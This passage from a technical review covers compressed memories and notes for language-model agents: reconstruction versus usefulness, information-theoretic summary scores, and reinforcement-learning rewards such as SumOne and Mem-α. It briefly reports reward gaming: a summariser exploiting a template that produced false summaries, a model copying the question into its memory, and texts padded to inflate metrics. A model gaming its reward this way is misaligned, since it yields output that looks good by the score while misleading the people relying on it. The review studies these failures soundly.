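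The damage was greater on a test in which the model has to write its answer. Llama 3.1 8B normally scored 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. When Tarasov and colleagues crammed only the examples, it scored 48%. When they crammed the question as well, it gave no valid answers. A random vector lowered the score by only half a point, so an unfamiliar input doesn't fully explain the drop. Gradient descent had shaped the vector to make the model produce the prompt, so the failure may be partly due to the model reciting the question instead of answering it.

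To find where the harm occurs, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in chosen layers of the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model. Blocking it in the first several layers returned HellaSwag accuracy to normal but progressively destroyed reconstruction. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. Attention to the vector is strongest in the late layers, but blocking it in any one of them made little difference. In the early layers, then, the vector both makes the model reproduce the text and disrupts its other work.

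Cramming is an artificial case because nothing in the procedure makes the vector resemble the model's normal inputs. Different learning rates led to very different vectors that reconstructed the same text equally well. A compressor that has to work on many texts and also learns from continuations or questions is more constrained. The experiment proves that perfect reconstruction does not guarantee usefulness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary systems produce vectors that reconstruct text well without being useful.

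Some evidence suggests that an additional training term can narrow the gap. Tarasov and colleagues added one that keeps the model's internal states close to those it has when reading the original text. In a small test with 16 texts, vectors trained with and without this term restored the text equally well, but the number of coherent continuations beyond the text rose from 8 to 10 with the term.

### Gaps that the reconstructor fills

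A language model used as the reconstructor has already learned many facts before it receives any memory. If a passage includes the fact that Einstein was born in Germany and the memory loses the country, the model can still supply it. The memory is then scored as if it contained that fact.

*When Less is More* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, Baidu and two other universities, exposes such gaps by altering facts in the source passage. If the passage gives Einstein's birthplace as France and the reconstruction gives it as Germany, the answer came from a model's prior knowledge, an error the study calls "knowledge overwriting". The study also tests for "semantic drift", in which the words stay the same but their relations change, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". In both tests, a model answers questions using the memory, and the score is the share of answers that agree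 with the source.

The researchers trained compressors of different sizes on a mixture of auto-encoding and continuation losses, using the same 8-billion-parameter reconstructor for each. The table gives results at 4-fold compression, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the model's F1 when it answers questions from the reconstructed text on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The model scored 33.3 with the original text and 9.1 with no text.

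| Compressor | BLEU | Altered facts | Relations | MuSiQue (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Llama 90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 | not tested |

The largest compressors had the best reconstruction scores but the least faithful memories, which is the "scaling paradox" in the study's subtitle. Faithfulness did not decline steadily with size, since at 64-fold compression the smallest compressors did poorly on everything and those with 3 or 4 billion parameters kept altered facts best. But on MuSiQue, answers got worse with each increase in size.

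The gap between the columns is surprisingly wide. With the 32-billion-parameter compressor, reconstructions of ordinary web text had a BLEU score of 0.97, yet only 60% of the relation questions about web text got the right answer. For both results to hold, the errors would have to fall mostly on the words the questions were about. That is possible, since the researchers designed the questions to catch small changes of role or scope, but this design also means the tests overstate how much of a typical text is wrong. The MuSiQue results are more persuasive because nobody designed those questions to expose compression errors.

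The reconstructor stayed the same, so its own knowledge can't by itself explain why larger compressors did worse. *When Less is More* suggests that larger compressors store a broader sense of what a passage is about, which is compatible with several plausible versions of the text. It also reports that the reconstructor was less certain of the next token when it worked from a larger compressor's memory, and that greater uncertainty was correlated with more mistakes about relations. These findings support the explanation but don't establish the cause.

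Other results show how much the score depends on the reconstructor as well as the memory. In *When Less is More*, the 4-billion-parameter compressor's BLEU at 16-fold compression was 0.86 with the usual reconstructor, 0.79 with a 4-billion-parameter one and 0.66 with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. *Data Distribution Matters* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2026) kept model size fixed and varied the models' earlier training. When a general-purpose model served as both compressor and reconstructor, BLEU was 80 out of 100. Replacing only the reconstructor with a version trained on code reduced it to 72, and replacing only the compressor reduced it to 65.

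One partial remedy is to subtract what the reconstructor could have predicted without the memory. Tarasov and colleagues do this by measuring a vector's information gain, which is the fall in total cross-entropy on the text when the model receives the vector. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain averaged about 4,400 bits, or roughly 3 bits for each of the 1,440 tokens. Subtraction removes the credit for easy guesses, but the total can't be used to check whether the memory has kept a particular fact, such as the altered birthplace.

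### Systems that do well on both

Some compressors reconstruct text well and also support good answers. In *GMSA*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide neighbouring tokens into equal groups, average the vectors in each group, and pass the results through a layer copied from the start of the reader, so that the reader receives vectors it can process. They train the compressor only by auto-encoding, then train the reader to answer questions from its output. On passages of 512 tokens, GMSA's BLEU was about 20 to 30% above ICAE's. At 4-fold compression, its average F1 across four question-answering datasets and one summarisation dataset was 44.3, against 22.2 for ICAE.

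This shows that a compressor trained only to reconstruct can be a good basis for question answering, but not that better reconstruction caused the better answers. ICAE also trains on reconstruction, so the comparison doesn't test that objective. The systems differ in how they form the vectors, and GMSA trains its reader extensively to use them. GMSA even beat the original model, which scored 37.2 with the full text. Compression can't add information to a text, so the reader's training probably helped a great deal.

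*CCF* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a compressor to turn each segment of a long text into a few keys and values. The training loss rewards predicting later segments from the compressed earlier ones. To test how much information was lost, the model has to repeat the original text from its compressed form. The paper reports accurate reconstruction and competitive prediction of long texts. Here too, the model does well at both reconstruction and prediction, but training on prediction could account for both.

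A good architecture can improve both reconstruction and answers, as the comparison of ICAE, 500xCompressor and EPL also suggests. Testing whether the reconstruction objective itself helps therefore requires changing only the loss, with the architecture and the reader's training held fixed. Liu and colleagues did this and found that auto-encoding hurt SAC but had mixed effects on 500xCompressor. *When Less is More* varied the balance between the two losses in its 0.6-billion-parameter compressor. Equal weights gave the best reconstruction and the best answers to questions about altered facts and relations, while putting 90% of the weight on either loss made both worse. Some training on reconstruction may therefore help when the later task depends on exact details.

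### Present and usable information

Given these results, it is useful to distinguish information that is present in a memory, meaning some procedure can recover it, from information that is usable, meaning the reader can draw on it while doing its ordinary work. If a developer saved Monday's payroll transcript as a zip file, all of it would be present, but an assistant that received the raw file as text on Thursday could use almost none of it.

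Using the reader itself as the reconstructor did not close this gap in the cramming experiments. The same frozen model did both jobs, and it could recite a question that it couldn't answer from the vector. Reconstruction tests whether the model can repeat a memory's source from the beginning. To answer a question, the model must find the relevant part and combine it with other text, and a vector that lets it repeat the source may not let it do this.

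When a reader can't directly use the information in compressed vectors, it can sometimes do so by writing out the text first and then reading it, as in the MuSiQue test. This saves storage, but the reconstructed text takes up as much of the context window as the original, and any errors in it look like ordinary text.

The gap should be smaller for written notes, because a language model can read them like any other text, but some gap remains. A reconstructor trained alongside the writer might rebuild Monday's session in detail from a note full of private abbreviations that a different model couldn't interpret on Thursday.

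## Measuring how much information a summary keeps

A good hundred-word note makes a two-hour session much easier to guess, even though it can't reproduce the session word for word. Researchers in automatic summarisation have measured this effect with tools from information theory, and several of their scores need only the source and the summary. They tested these scores mostly on news articles, so the results apply to notes between sessions only by analogy.

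### Mutual information

Suppose Monday's payroll session could have gone in eight equally likely ways, depending on three independent yes-or-no facts: whether the tests need a local database, whether the bug was in overtime pay, and whether the programmer wants to see plans first. Someone who knows none of these facts is missing 3 bits of information. A note with two of the facts leaves 1 bit missing, so it carries 2 bits about the session, even if it states each fact twice.

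Mutual information is this reduction in uncertainty. For a source $X$ and a memory $Z$,

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

where $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify the source, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average number still needed after reading the memory. If a writer gets a fact wrong at random one time in ten, its notes carry only 0.53 bits about that fact. But a writer that always records the opposite of the truth conveys the full bit, because a reader who knew the habit could reverse it. Mutual information therefore measures what an ideal reader could infer, and a developer has to check separately whether the note is true.

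Mutual information describes a writer's average behaviour over many sessions. The score for a single note is pointwise mutual information, $\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}$, which *PromptNCE* (2026) calls the natural quantity for scoring individual pairs of texts.

Neither version can be calculated exactly for text, because nobody knows the probability of every possible transcript and each transcript occurs only once. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extends an earlier proof that samples alone can't solve this problem. Given $N$ pairs of texts, a method that assumes nothing about their distribution can reliably certify at most $\log_2(2kN^2)$ bits, where $1/k$ is an added chance of exceptions. With a thousand pairs and $k = 20$, the limit is about 25 bits, and a transcript can easily contain thousands. Practical estimators avoid the limit by trusting a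 language model's probabilities or fitting a simple distribution, so their accuracy depends on those assumptions.

### Rate and distortion

A complete copy of the source carries all of its information, and no memory can carry more information about the source than that. A writer rewarded only for mutual information should therefore copy the whole transcript. The score is useful only when combined with a limit or penalty on length.

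Rate-distortion theory describes the resulting trade-off. The rate is the amount of information kept, and the distortion is the average loss from what is missing or wrong. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps distortion to at most $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(z \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le D} I(X;Z)$$

If a session consists of 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, a perfect memory needs 100 bits. A memory that may get 11% of them wrong needs at least 50 bits.

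It is difficult to choose what to count as loss. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply the theory to caches, prompts and agents' notes, and count errors on later tasks as loss. By their formula, not knowing the later question adds its entropy, $H(Q)$, to the storage needed. In the example, if Thursday's question is equally likely to concern any of the 100 facts, this adds $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. But a writer who knows the question needs to store 1 bit, and one who doesn't has to store all 100 to be sure of answering correctly. The actual difference is 99 bits, so their formula can give a figure that is far too low.

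*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) measures loss only by how much worse decisions become. For a given question, two very different histories can share a memory if one action is nearly the best for both. If Thursday's assistant should start the database first whichever bug Monday's session found, the memory can omit the bug for that purpose. Applying this rule requires knowing how good each later action would be. A task-agnostic score needs a substitute for that knowledge, and a common one is how improbable the source is under a language model.

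### The Shannon Score

In 1998 Hovy and Lin proposed testing summaries with a guessing game. Three people guess a document letter by letter. One sees the document, one sees only the summary and one sees neither. The better the summary, the fewer guesses the person with the summary needs. The game was impractical because guessing without help sometimes took over three hours. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the people with GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

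They add up the model's surprise at each token of the document $D$, which gives $I(D) = -\log p(D)$. They repeat this with the summary $S$ placed before the document, and again with the document itself placed there. The Shannon Score is

$$s(D,S) = \frac{I(D) - I(D \mid S)}{I(D) - I(D \mid D)}$$

The numerator, which they call the Information Difference, is the model's estimate of pointwise mutual information. Tarasov and colleagues used the same quantity to measure how much text a vector held. The denominator is how much a full copy helps.

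One example is an article about a gray whale's record migration. The model's surprise at the article was 580 without help and 52 when a copy of the article came first. An accurate one-sentence summary reduced it to 482, for a score of $98/528$, or 0.19. A nonsensical sentence built from the article's words reduced it to 540, for a score of 0.08, so relevant vocabulary raises the score somewhat even without meaning. A full copy scores 1 by definition.

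On 100 news articles, the human-written summary always scored higher than both a shuffled version of itself and a summary of a different article. Egan and colleagues then used SummEval, a set of 1,700 summaries from 17 systems that experts had rated on four qualities. They ranked the systems by average Shannon Score and by expert rating, and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.60 for relevance and 0.63 for consistency with the source. The Shannon Score also tended to be higher for longer summaries. Its correlation with length across individual summaries was 0.43, compared with 0.21 for the experts' relevance ratings.

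The paper scored each sentence without the preceding ones so that long documents would fit into GPT-2. A name that appears in ten sentences is then hard to predict all ten times, so a summary that includes it gets credit ten times. Giving the model the previous sentence as well improved agreement with experts on consistency but reduced it on the other three qualities.

### BLANC

BLANC, a slightly older score, asks a model to fill in missing words instead of predicting the whole text. Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, take each sentence of the document and hide every sixth word, skipping words of fewer than four letters. They shift the starting point and repeat until every eligible word has had a turn. BERT, a model trained to fill such gaps, guesses the hidden words twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops of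 the same length. The score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{BLANC} = A_{\text{summary}} - A_{\text{filler}}$$

If BERT fills 30 of 100 gaps correctly with the full stops and 42 with the summary, the score is 0.12. Typical scores lie between 0 and 0.3. A second version briefly trains BERT on the summary instead of placing it in the input. Success at predicting masked words can also be used as a reward to train a memory writer.

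Ten people rated 555 summaries of news articles. BLANC's scores matched their average rating at least as closely as about three of the ten raters matched the others. A follow-up, *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), found settings at which BLANC was about as sensitive as a human annotator to almost all the qualities tested.

BLANC depends even more on length than the Shannon Score does. Its correlation with the ratio of summary length to document length was 0.75, versus 0.31 for human ratings. Vasilyev and colleagues therefore compare summaries of similar length, and suggest dividing the score by this ratio when lengths differ. To guard against copying, they also offer the option of leaving out of the scoring any document sentence that appears word for word in the summary, but a lightly paraphrased sentence would still count.

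### COSMIC

The Shannon Score and BLANC grade one summary at a time, while *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) grades a summariser as a whole by estimating the mutual information between many sources and their summaries. It first turns each source and summary into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It then fits mixtures of four bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculates how much a summary's vector reduces the uncertainty about its source's vector.

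The paper's argument for COSMIC is that mutual information sets upper and lower limits on the error in any later classification task. These limits can be very loose. A note that preserves 99 of 100 facts has nearly maximal mutual information, but its reader has to guess if a later question is about the missing fact. The case for using COSMIC to predict performance on later tasks therefore rests on experiments.

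Darrin and colleagues ran four classifiers on both the sources and the summaries, and checked how often the labels matched. The classifiers labelled sentiment, emotion, policy area and whether ChatGPT had written the text. Across summarisers, COSMIC's correlation with this agreement was between 0.56 and 0.63. BERTScore, an older measure that compares the vectors of individual words, did slightly better on three of the tasks and much better on the fourth, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.75. COSMIC beat BERTScore most clearly at predicting the similarity between source and summary embeddings, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.61. This is weaker evidence of usefulness, because COSMIC is itself computed from embeddings.

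The table shows how well each score's ranking of the SummEval systems agrees with the experts' ranking. The COSMIC figures come from summaries that the experts had not rated, which puts COSMIC at a disadvantage.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
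| COSMIC | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Summary length alone | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

With only 17 systems, small differences mean little. Length alone gets a surprisingly large part of the way on consistency.

### Estimators since 2025

Newer estimators use stronger language models directly. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, study small models that condense documents for larger ones. For a summary $z$ of document $x$, they compare the probability of writing $z$ from $x$ with the average probability of writing it from any of $N$ documents:

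$$\log p(z \mid x) - \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z \mid x_l)$$

Averaging over many summaries gives the estimate of mutual information. Dividing it by the number of tokens in the summary gives an information rate, which favors shorter summaries. Summaries from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as those from one with 1.5 billion, and led to 1.6 times the accuracy. On web pages, mutual information had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

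This estimate can't exceed $\log N$. With 20 patient records, the ceiling is 4.3 bits, and a summary can reach it by giving only the patient's name, since that is enough to tell the record from the others. The largest Qwen and Gemma models reached the ceiling on a set of medical records. At the ceiling, the score can't distinguish an adequate summary from an excellent one. The summaries were also written for a known question, and the estimate is conditioned on that question, so the published results don't test a task-agnostic score.

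Researchers have also recently tested whether a writer can inflate these scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, altered texts in ways that added no information, such as appending empty filler or rewriting them in another style. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but were easy to fool. Scores based on mutual information were much harder to inflate, especially a new one that works statement by statement. Robertson and Koyejo had a model decide whether two texts came from the same source, then calculated a score by adding its success rates on true and mismatched pairs and subtracting one. Under attack, this method distinguished faithful texts from problematic ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, while the AUC for judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

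Both papers rely on the data-processing inequality, which implies that rewriting a text can't add information about a reference the writer hasn't seen. But a memory writer has seen its reference, the session transcript, so it can always add information about the transcript, including in forms no ordinary reader could use. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that imperceptible artefacts could make a summary highly informative yet unintelligible to people.

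### Questions written from the source

A more direct way to measure coverage is to have one model write questions from the source and another answer them from the memory alone. The score is the share of correct answers. *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to train a 4-billion-parameter model to maintain memory across many sessions of conversation, so its results directly concern memory between sessions.

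Before reinforcement learning begins, a stronger model reads each session together with the most similar entries from earlier memory, and writes questions with answers. During training, the memory writer produces several alternative updates for the session. For each one, another model answers the questions by retrieving entries from the updated memory, and a judge marks the answers. The reward is

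$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid}] \cdot \text{accuracy} \cdot (1 - \lambda \ell)$$

An update in the wrong format gets a reward of zero. The penalty $\ell$ runs from 0 to 1, and for most kinds of entry it rises when the update is much longer or much shorter than an expert model's. With four of five answers correct, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.2$, the reward is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

Each session thus produces its own reward, which is what "dense" means here. As in Yan and colleagues' training, all the alternatives start from the same memory, so an old mistake hardly affects their ranking. Although it had trained on a different dataset, the model scored 84.23% on LoCoMo, a test with conversations of up to 35 sessions, and outperformed Claude 4.5 Sonnet writing memories in the same framework. The result reflects the whole system, including an initial phase in which the model imitated Claude.

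Vasilyev and colleagues objected to question-based scores in 2020 because someone must choose from a vast set of possible questions. Suppose a model writes five questions about Monday's session: three about the overtime bug, one about the database and one about the programmer's wish to see plans. A note that covers the bug and the database scores 0.8, and a note that covers the database and the wish scores 0.4. If the bug never returns, the second note will be more useful. The choice of questions amounts to a forecast of what later sessions will need, even though the score is calculated without using any later session.

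The Shannon Score has a weighting too, since it counts each part of the source by how hard it is to predict. With questions, a developer can see the weighting and change it. Getting the weighting right is important. In a pilot study for *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a model answered 96.0% of questions correctly from compressed texts that kept all the evidence a question required, and 11.5% from texts that had lost some of it. The study used only questions for which at least one compressor had kept all the evidence, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that losing evidence leads to more wrong answers.

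### Paying for brevity

Some training methods reward short memories explicitly. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, use the compression reward

$$r_3 = 1 - \frac{l_m}{l_c}$$

where $l_m$ is the total length of the memory and $l_c$ is the total length of the input. For an 8,000-token session, a full copy scores 0, a 130-token note scores 0.984 and an empty memory scores 1. The best possible memory by this measure contains nothing.

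The small gap between 0.984 and 1 offers no protection, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If length were the only reward, an empty draft would still get a large advantage over slightly longer ones. Length can therefore only be one term among several. Mem-α combines it with three others:

$$r = r_1 + r_2 + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_4$$

Here $r_1$ is accuracy on questions about the whole history, $r_2$ is the share of memory operations that run correctly, and $r_4$ is the share that another model judges valid. $r_1$ and $r_3$ depend on the final memory, so the writer receives them only after processing all the input.

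The weight $\beta$ determines how strongly the score penalizes length, much as rate-distortion theory would suggest. Leaving the other two terms aside, an extra entry of $\Delta l$ tokens improves the score if it raises accuracy by more than $\beta\,\Delta l / l_c$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an 80-token entry on the 8,000-token session has to raise accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. An entry that no question covers can't meet even this low threshold, so training will favour dropping the programmer's wish to see plans if no question covers it.

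### Information about a known answer

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, also reward a memory for making a text easier to predict, but the text is the correct answer to a question. Their agent reads a long document in pieces, knowing the question $x$ from the start, and keeps a memory $M$ of up to 1,024 tokens. The information gain is

$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\Big[\log P(y^* \mid x, M) - \log P(y^* \mid x, \varnothing)\Big]$$

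where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $|y^*|$ is its length in tokens and $\varnothing$ is an empty memory. If the memory raises the probability of each answer token from one eighth to one half, the gain is 2 bits per token. Training adds this reward only to attempts that already gave the right answer, where it separates memories that strongly support the answer from those that barely do.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 5.6% before training on LongMemEval, a test built from long chat histories. Accuracy rose to 10.0% with a reward for correct answers alone and to 12.8% with information gain added. Han and colleagues compared a supporting passage with two copies in which facts had been changed. Information gain nearly always ranked the original first, while embedding similarity often did not.

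Scoring Monday's note with this reward would require Thursday's question and its correct answer, so the reward isn't task-agnostic and can't be computed on Monday. Han and colleagues also tested a version that needs no answer, which rewarded the memory for making the question itself easier to predict. The model soon learned to copy the question into its memory, and accuracy on LongMemEval fell to 8.0%, below the result for training on correct answers alone.

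## Rewarding a memory for what can be rebuilt from it

Scoring a note with questions requires someone to choose the questions. A developer can avoid this by hiding parts of the source and checking whether a model can restore them using the note. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) used this kind of test to train a news summariser in *The Summary Loop*. Their program blanked out every occurrence of the 15 most distinctive words in each article, and a BERT model guessed the missing words using the summary. The summariser's reward was the share of words BERT guessed correctly with the summary, minus the share it guessed correctly without it, plus a bonus for fluent prose.

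The subtraction mattered because BERT filled about a third of the gaps without any summary. In one case, the summariser learned to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the slots with names and keywords from the article. This earned a small but steady reward, but it often made the summary false. Laban and colleagues added a penalty for such templates, but a manual check still found inaccuracies in 24% of the final model's summaries.

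Two systems from 2026, SumOne and MemTrain, apply masked reconstruction to the memories of AI agents. Both learn from single long tasks or documents, so their results may not fully apply to notes kept between sessions.

### How SumOne computes its reward

*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter model to write memory for other agents. When an agent's context reaches a limit (32,000 tokens in the paper's tests), the model replaces the older history with a summary. The agent then continues with its instructions, any earlier summaries, the new summary and the most recent turns.

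For training, they collected about 5,000 such moments from recorded web searches and programming tasks. At each one, the writer reads the old history and the context that the agent will keep, and produces eight candidate summaries. A program divides the old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model then acts as the reconstructor. It receives the kept context, the visible blocks and one of the summaries, and writes out the missing blocks. Finally, a judge model compares each rebuilt block $i$ with the original. Recall $r_i$ is the share of the original content that the reconstructor recovered, and precision $p_i$ is the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports. The reward for a summary $S$ is

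$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $|S|$ is the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length and $\lambda$ sets the price of length.

Suppose Monday's payroll session fills four blocks. The program hides block 2, in which the tests fail until the assistant starts a local database, and block 4, in which the assistant corrects the rounding of overtime pay. Summary A takes 300 tokens and covers both events briefly. Summary B takes 100 tokens and describes only the overtime fix, but in detail. With B, the reconstructor wrongly guesses that the tests failed because a software library was missing. The table gives made-up scores for the two summaries, with $L_{\max} = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

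| Summary | Block 2: recall + precision | Block 4: recall + precision | Mean | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 1.37 |
| B | 0.1 + 0.3 | 0.8 + 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.04 |

Training makes A more likely and B less likely. If both hidden blocks had concerned overtime pay, B would probably have scored higher. But the writer has no information about which blocks the program will hide, so over many draws it scores best by covering the whole history.

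The reward is immediate and task-agnostic, and its credit is local. The eight candidates share a masked history, so what the reconstructor can guess from the visible blocks raises all their scores by roughly the same amount. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean, so SumOne doesn't need the explicit subtraction that Laban and colleagues used.

The visible blocks create a different problem. The reward roughly approximates the mutual information between the summary and the hidden blocks, given what the reconstructor can already see. If a fact appears in $m$ blocks and the program hides half of all blocks, the chance that every mention is hidden is about $1/2^m$, or about 6% for a fact in four blocks. The rest of the time, the reconstructor can read the fact in a visible block, so the summary gets little credit for including it. The Shannon Score has the opposite bias because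 it rewards a summary again each time a repeated name comes up. SumOne's bias seems worse for a memory, because a project's standing rules tend to come up often and the eventual reader won't have the visible blocks.

Precision also measures the reconstruction, not the summary. If the payroll note includes the unsupported line "the programmer is satisfied once the tests pass", the note loses points only if the reconstructor uses that line to fill a gap.

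### One model, three kinds of training

To test the reconstruction reward, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared three versions of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. They prompted the first to summarise without further training, trained the second using a judge model's overall rating of each summary as the reward, and trained the third using reconstruction as the reward. The two trained versions had the same data, number of steps and length penalty.

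In DeepSearchQA, an agent answers difficult questions by searching the web, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes real bugs in open-source software. The agent was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. LongMemEval-S tests memory of long chat histories. The table also includes CoMem, a separate memory writer that Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained to leave an agent's next action unchanged.

| Memory | DeepSearchQA (F1) | SWE-bench Verified (share fixed) | LongMemEval-S (share correct) |
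|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Quality judge as reward | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction as reward | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

On the two agent tasks, reconstruction recovers most of the performance that prompting loses. It also beats the summaries that the much larger agent wrote for itself, which scored 0.44 and 0.56. The average cost fell from $0.286 with the full history to $0.071 per SWE-bench task, and from $0.170 to $0.038 per search question.

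The judge's rating was a much less effective reward, and on LongMemEval-S the model did worse with this training than without it. One likely reason is that a judge can give a high rating to a summary that reads well but lacks the details needed for reconstruction.

This is good evidence that a task-agnostic reward can improve results on later steps of a task, but the margins are less certain than they appear in the table. If the tests covered all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the lead of 0.05 over the judge-trained model is only about 1.6 standard errors. SumOne's summaries were also longer than those from prompting alone. On SWE-bench they were 31% of the length of the original history, compared with 23% for prompting alone, and on LongMemEval-S they were 11%, compared with 6%, so some of the improvement may come from writing more. The ablation gives no lengths for the judge-trained summaries.

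The same SumOne model worked for four other agent models without retraining. On SWE-bench Verified, their scores were 0.03 to 0.08 higher with its summaries than with their own, but still 0.04 to 0.08 lower than with the full history. The summaries evidently don't rely on private abbreviations that only the reconstructor understands. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the Qwen agent inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, SumOne only tied with self-summary on DeepSearchQA, at 0.47.

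### Questions that reconstruction answers badly

LongMemEval-S is the only one of these tests that involves memory across sessions. *RecMem* (2026) reports that it has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens in 30 to 40 sessions. The benchmark's original paper, *LongMemEval* (2024), reports that most questions need evidence from several sessions, sometimes six. The results differ greatly by question type.

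| Question type | Prompting | Quality judge | Reconstruction | CoMem | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Several sessions | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Time and order | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Updated facts | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Questions about updated facts test for the current value of something that changed during the history. On these, the judge-trained model scored 0.28 higher than the reconstruction-trained one. The benchmark has only 78 such questions, but the gap is more than three standard errors. The reconstruction reward may be the cause. Suppose the programmer first asks to see a plan before every change and later asks for plans only before large ones. If the program hides the earlier block, the summary gets credit for helping to restore the old rule, even though it no longer applies.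 The reward has no term for which value is current. Whether a value is current probably does affect how a judge rates a summary and how well an agent can act on it, which fits CoMem's score of 0.61.

On questions that combine several sessions, prompting scored 0.10 higher than training on reconstruction. With 133 questions, that gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and prompting also scored slightly higher than the full history, so chance may have played a part. Still, training on reconstruction clearly did not help with these questions.

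*SGMem* (2025) gives the number of questions of each type as 156, 133, 133 and 78, in the order of the table. Weighting the results by these numbers gives overall scores of 0.42 for reconstruction and 0.39 for prompting, instead of the published 0.47 and 0.43. The weighted scores for the judge-trained model and CoMem match the published ones. Reconstruction scores higher than prompting either way, but a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 on 500 questions is too small to establish that it makes better memories across sessions.

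### How much to hide and how much to charge for length

Zhang, Li and colleagues tried hiding 25%, 50% and 75% of the blocks, and 50% gave the best results on both DeepSearchQA and LongMemEval-S. With 25% hidden, so much of the history is visible that the reconstructor has little need for the summary. Hiding 75% made results substantially worse, even though it should reduce the bias against repeated facts. The reconstructor probably fails to fill most of the gaps whichever summary it gets, so the differences between the summaries' scores become noisy.

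They also compared four values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.1 worked best. At 0.1, a summary of the maximum length loses only 0.1 points, while perfect recall and precision would earn 2. Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.2 still lowered the DeepSearchQA score from 0.48 to 0.45 and the LongMemEval-S score from 0.47 to 0.38. The LongMemEval-S drop is about twice SumOne's published lead over prompting. A small penalty can have this effect if summaries of the same history differ little in how well they support reconstruction.

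These tests used two of the benchmarks from the main comparison, so the settings that suit reconstruction on them are known. The judge-trained model, however, used a length penalty that was not tuned for it.

### Preserving what the agent does next

CoMem's reward is closer to a usefulness reward. Zhang, Dong and colleagues first record a frozen agent working through programming tasks with its full history. A 4-billion-parameter memory writer then summarises everything except the last few turns, and the frozen agent proposes an action from the summary and those turns. The reward is the similarity between this action and the one the agent took with the full history:

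$$R(s) = \text{sim}(\hat a_t,\, a_t^*)$$

The developer can compute this reward without rerunning the task or waiting for its outcome. However, the reward measures only whether the summary preserves the agent's behaviour. If the agent would have made a mistake with the full history, the summary gets credit for leading it to the same mistake.

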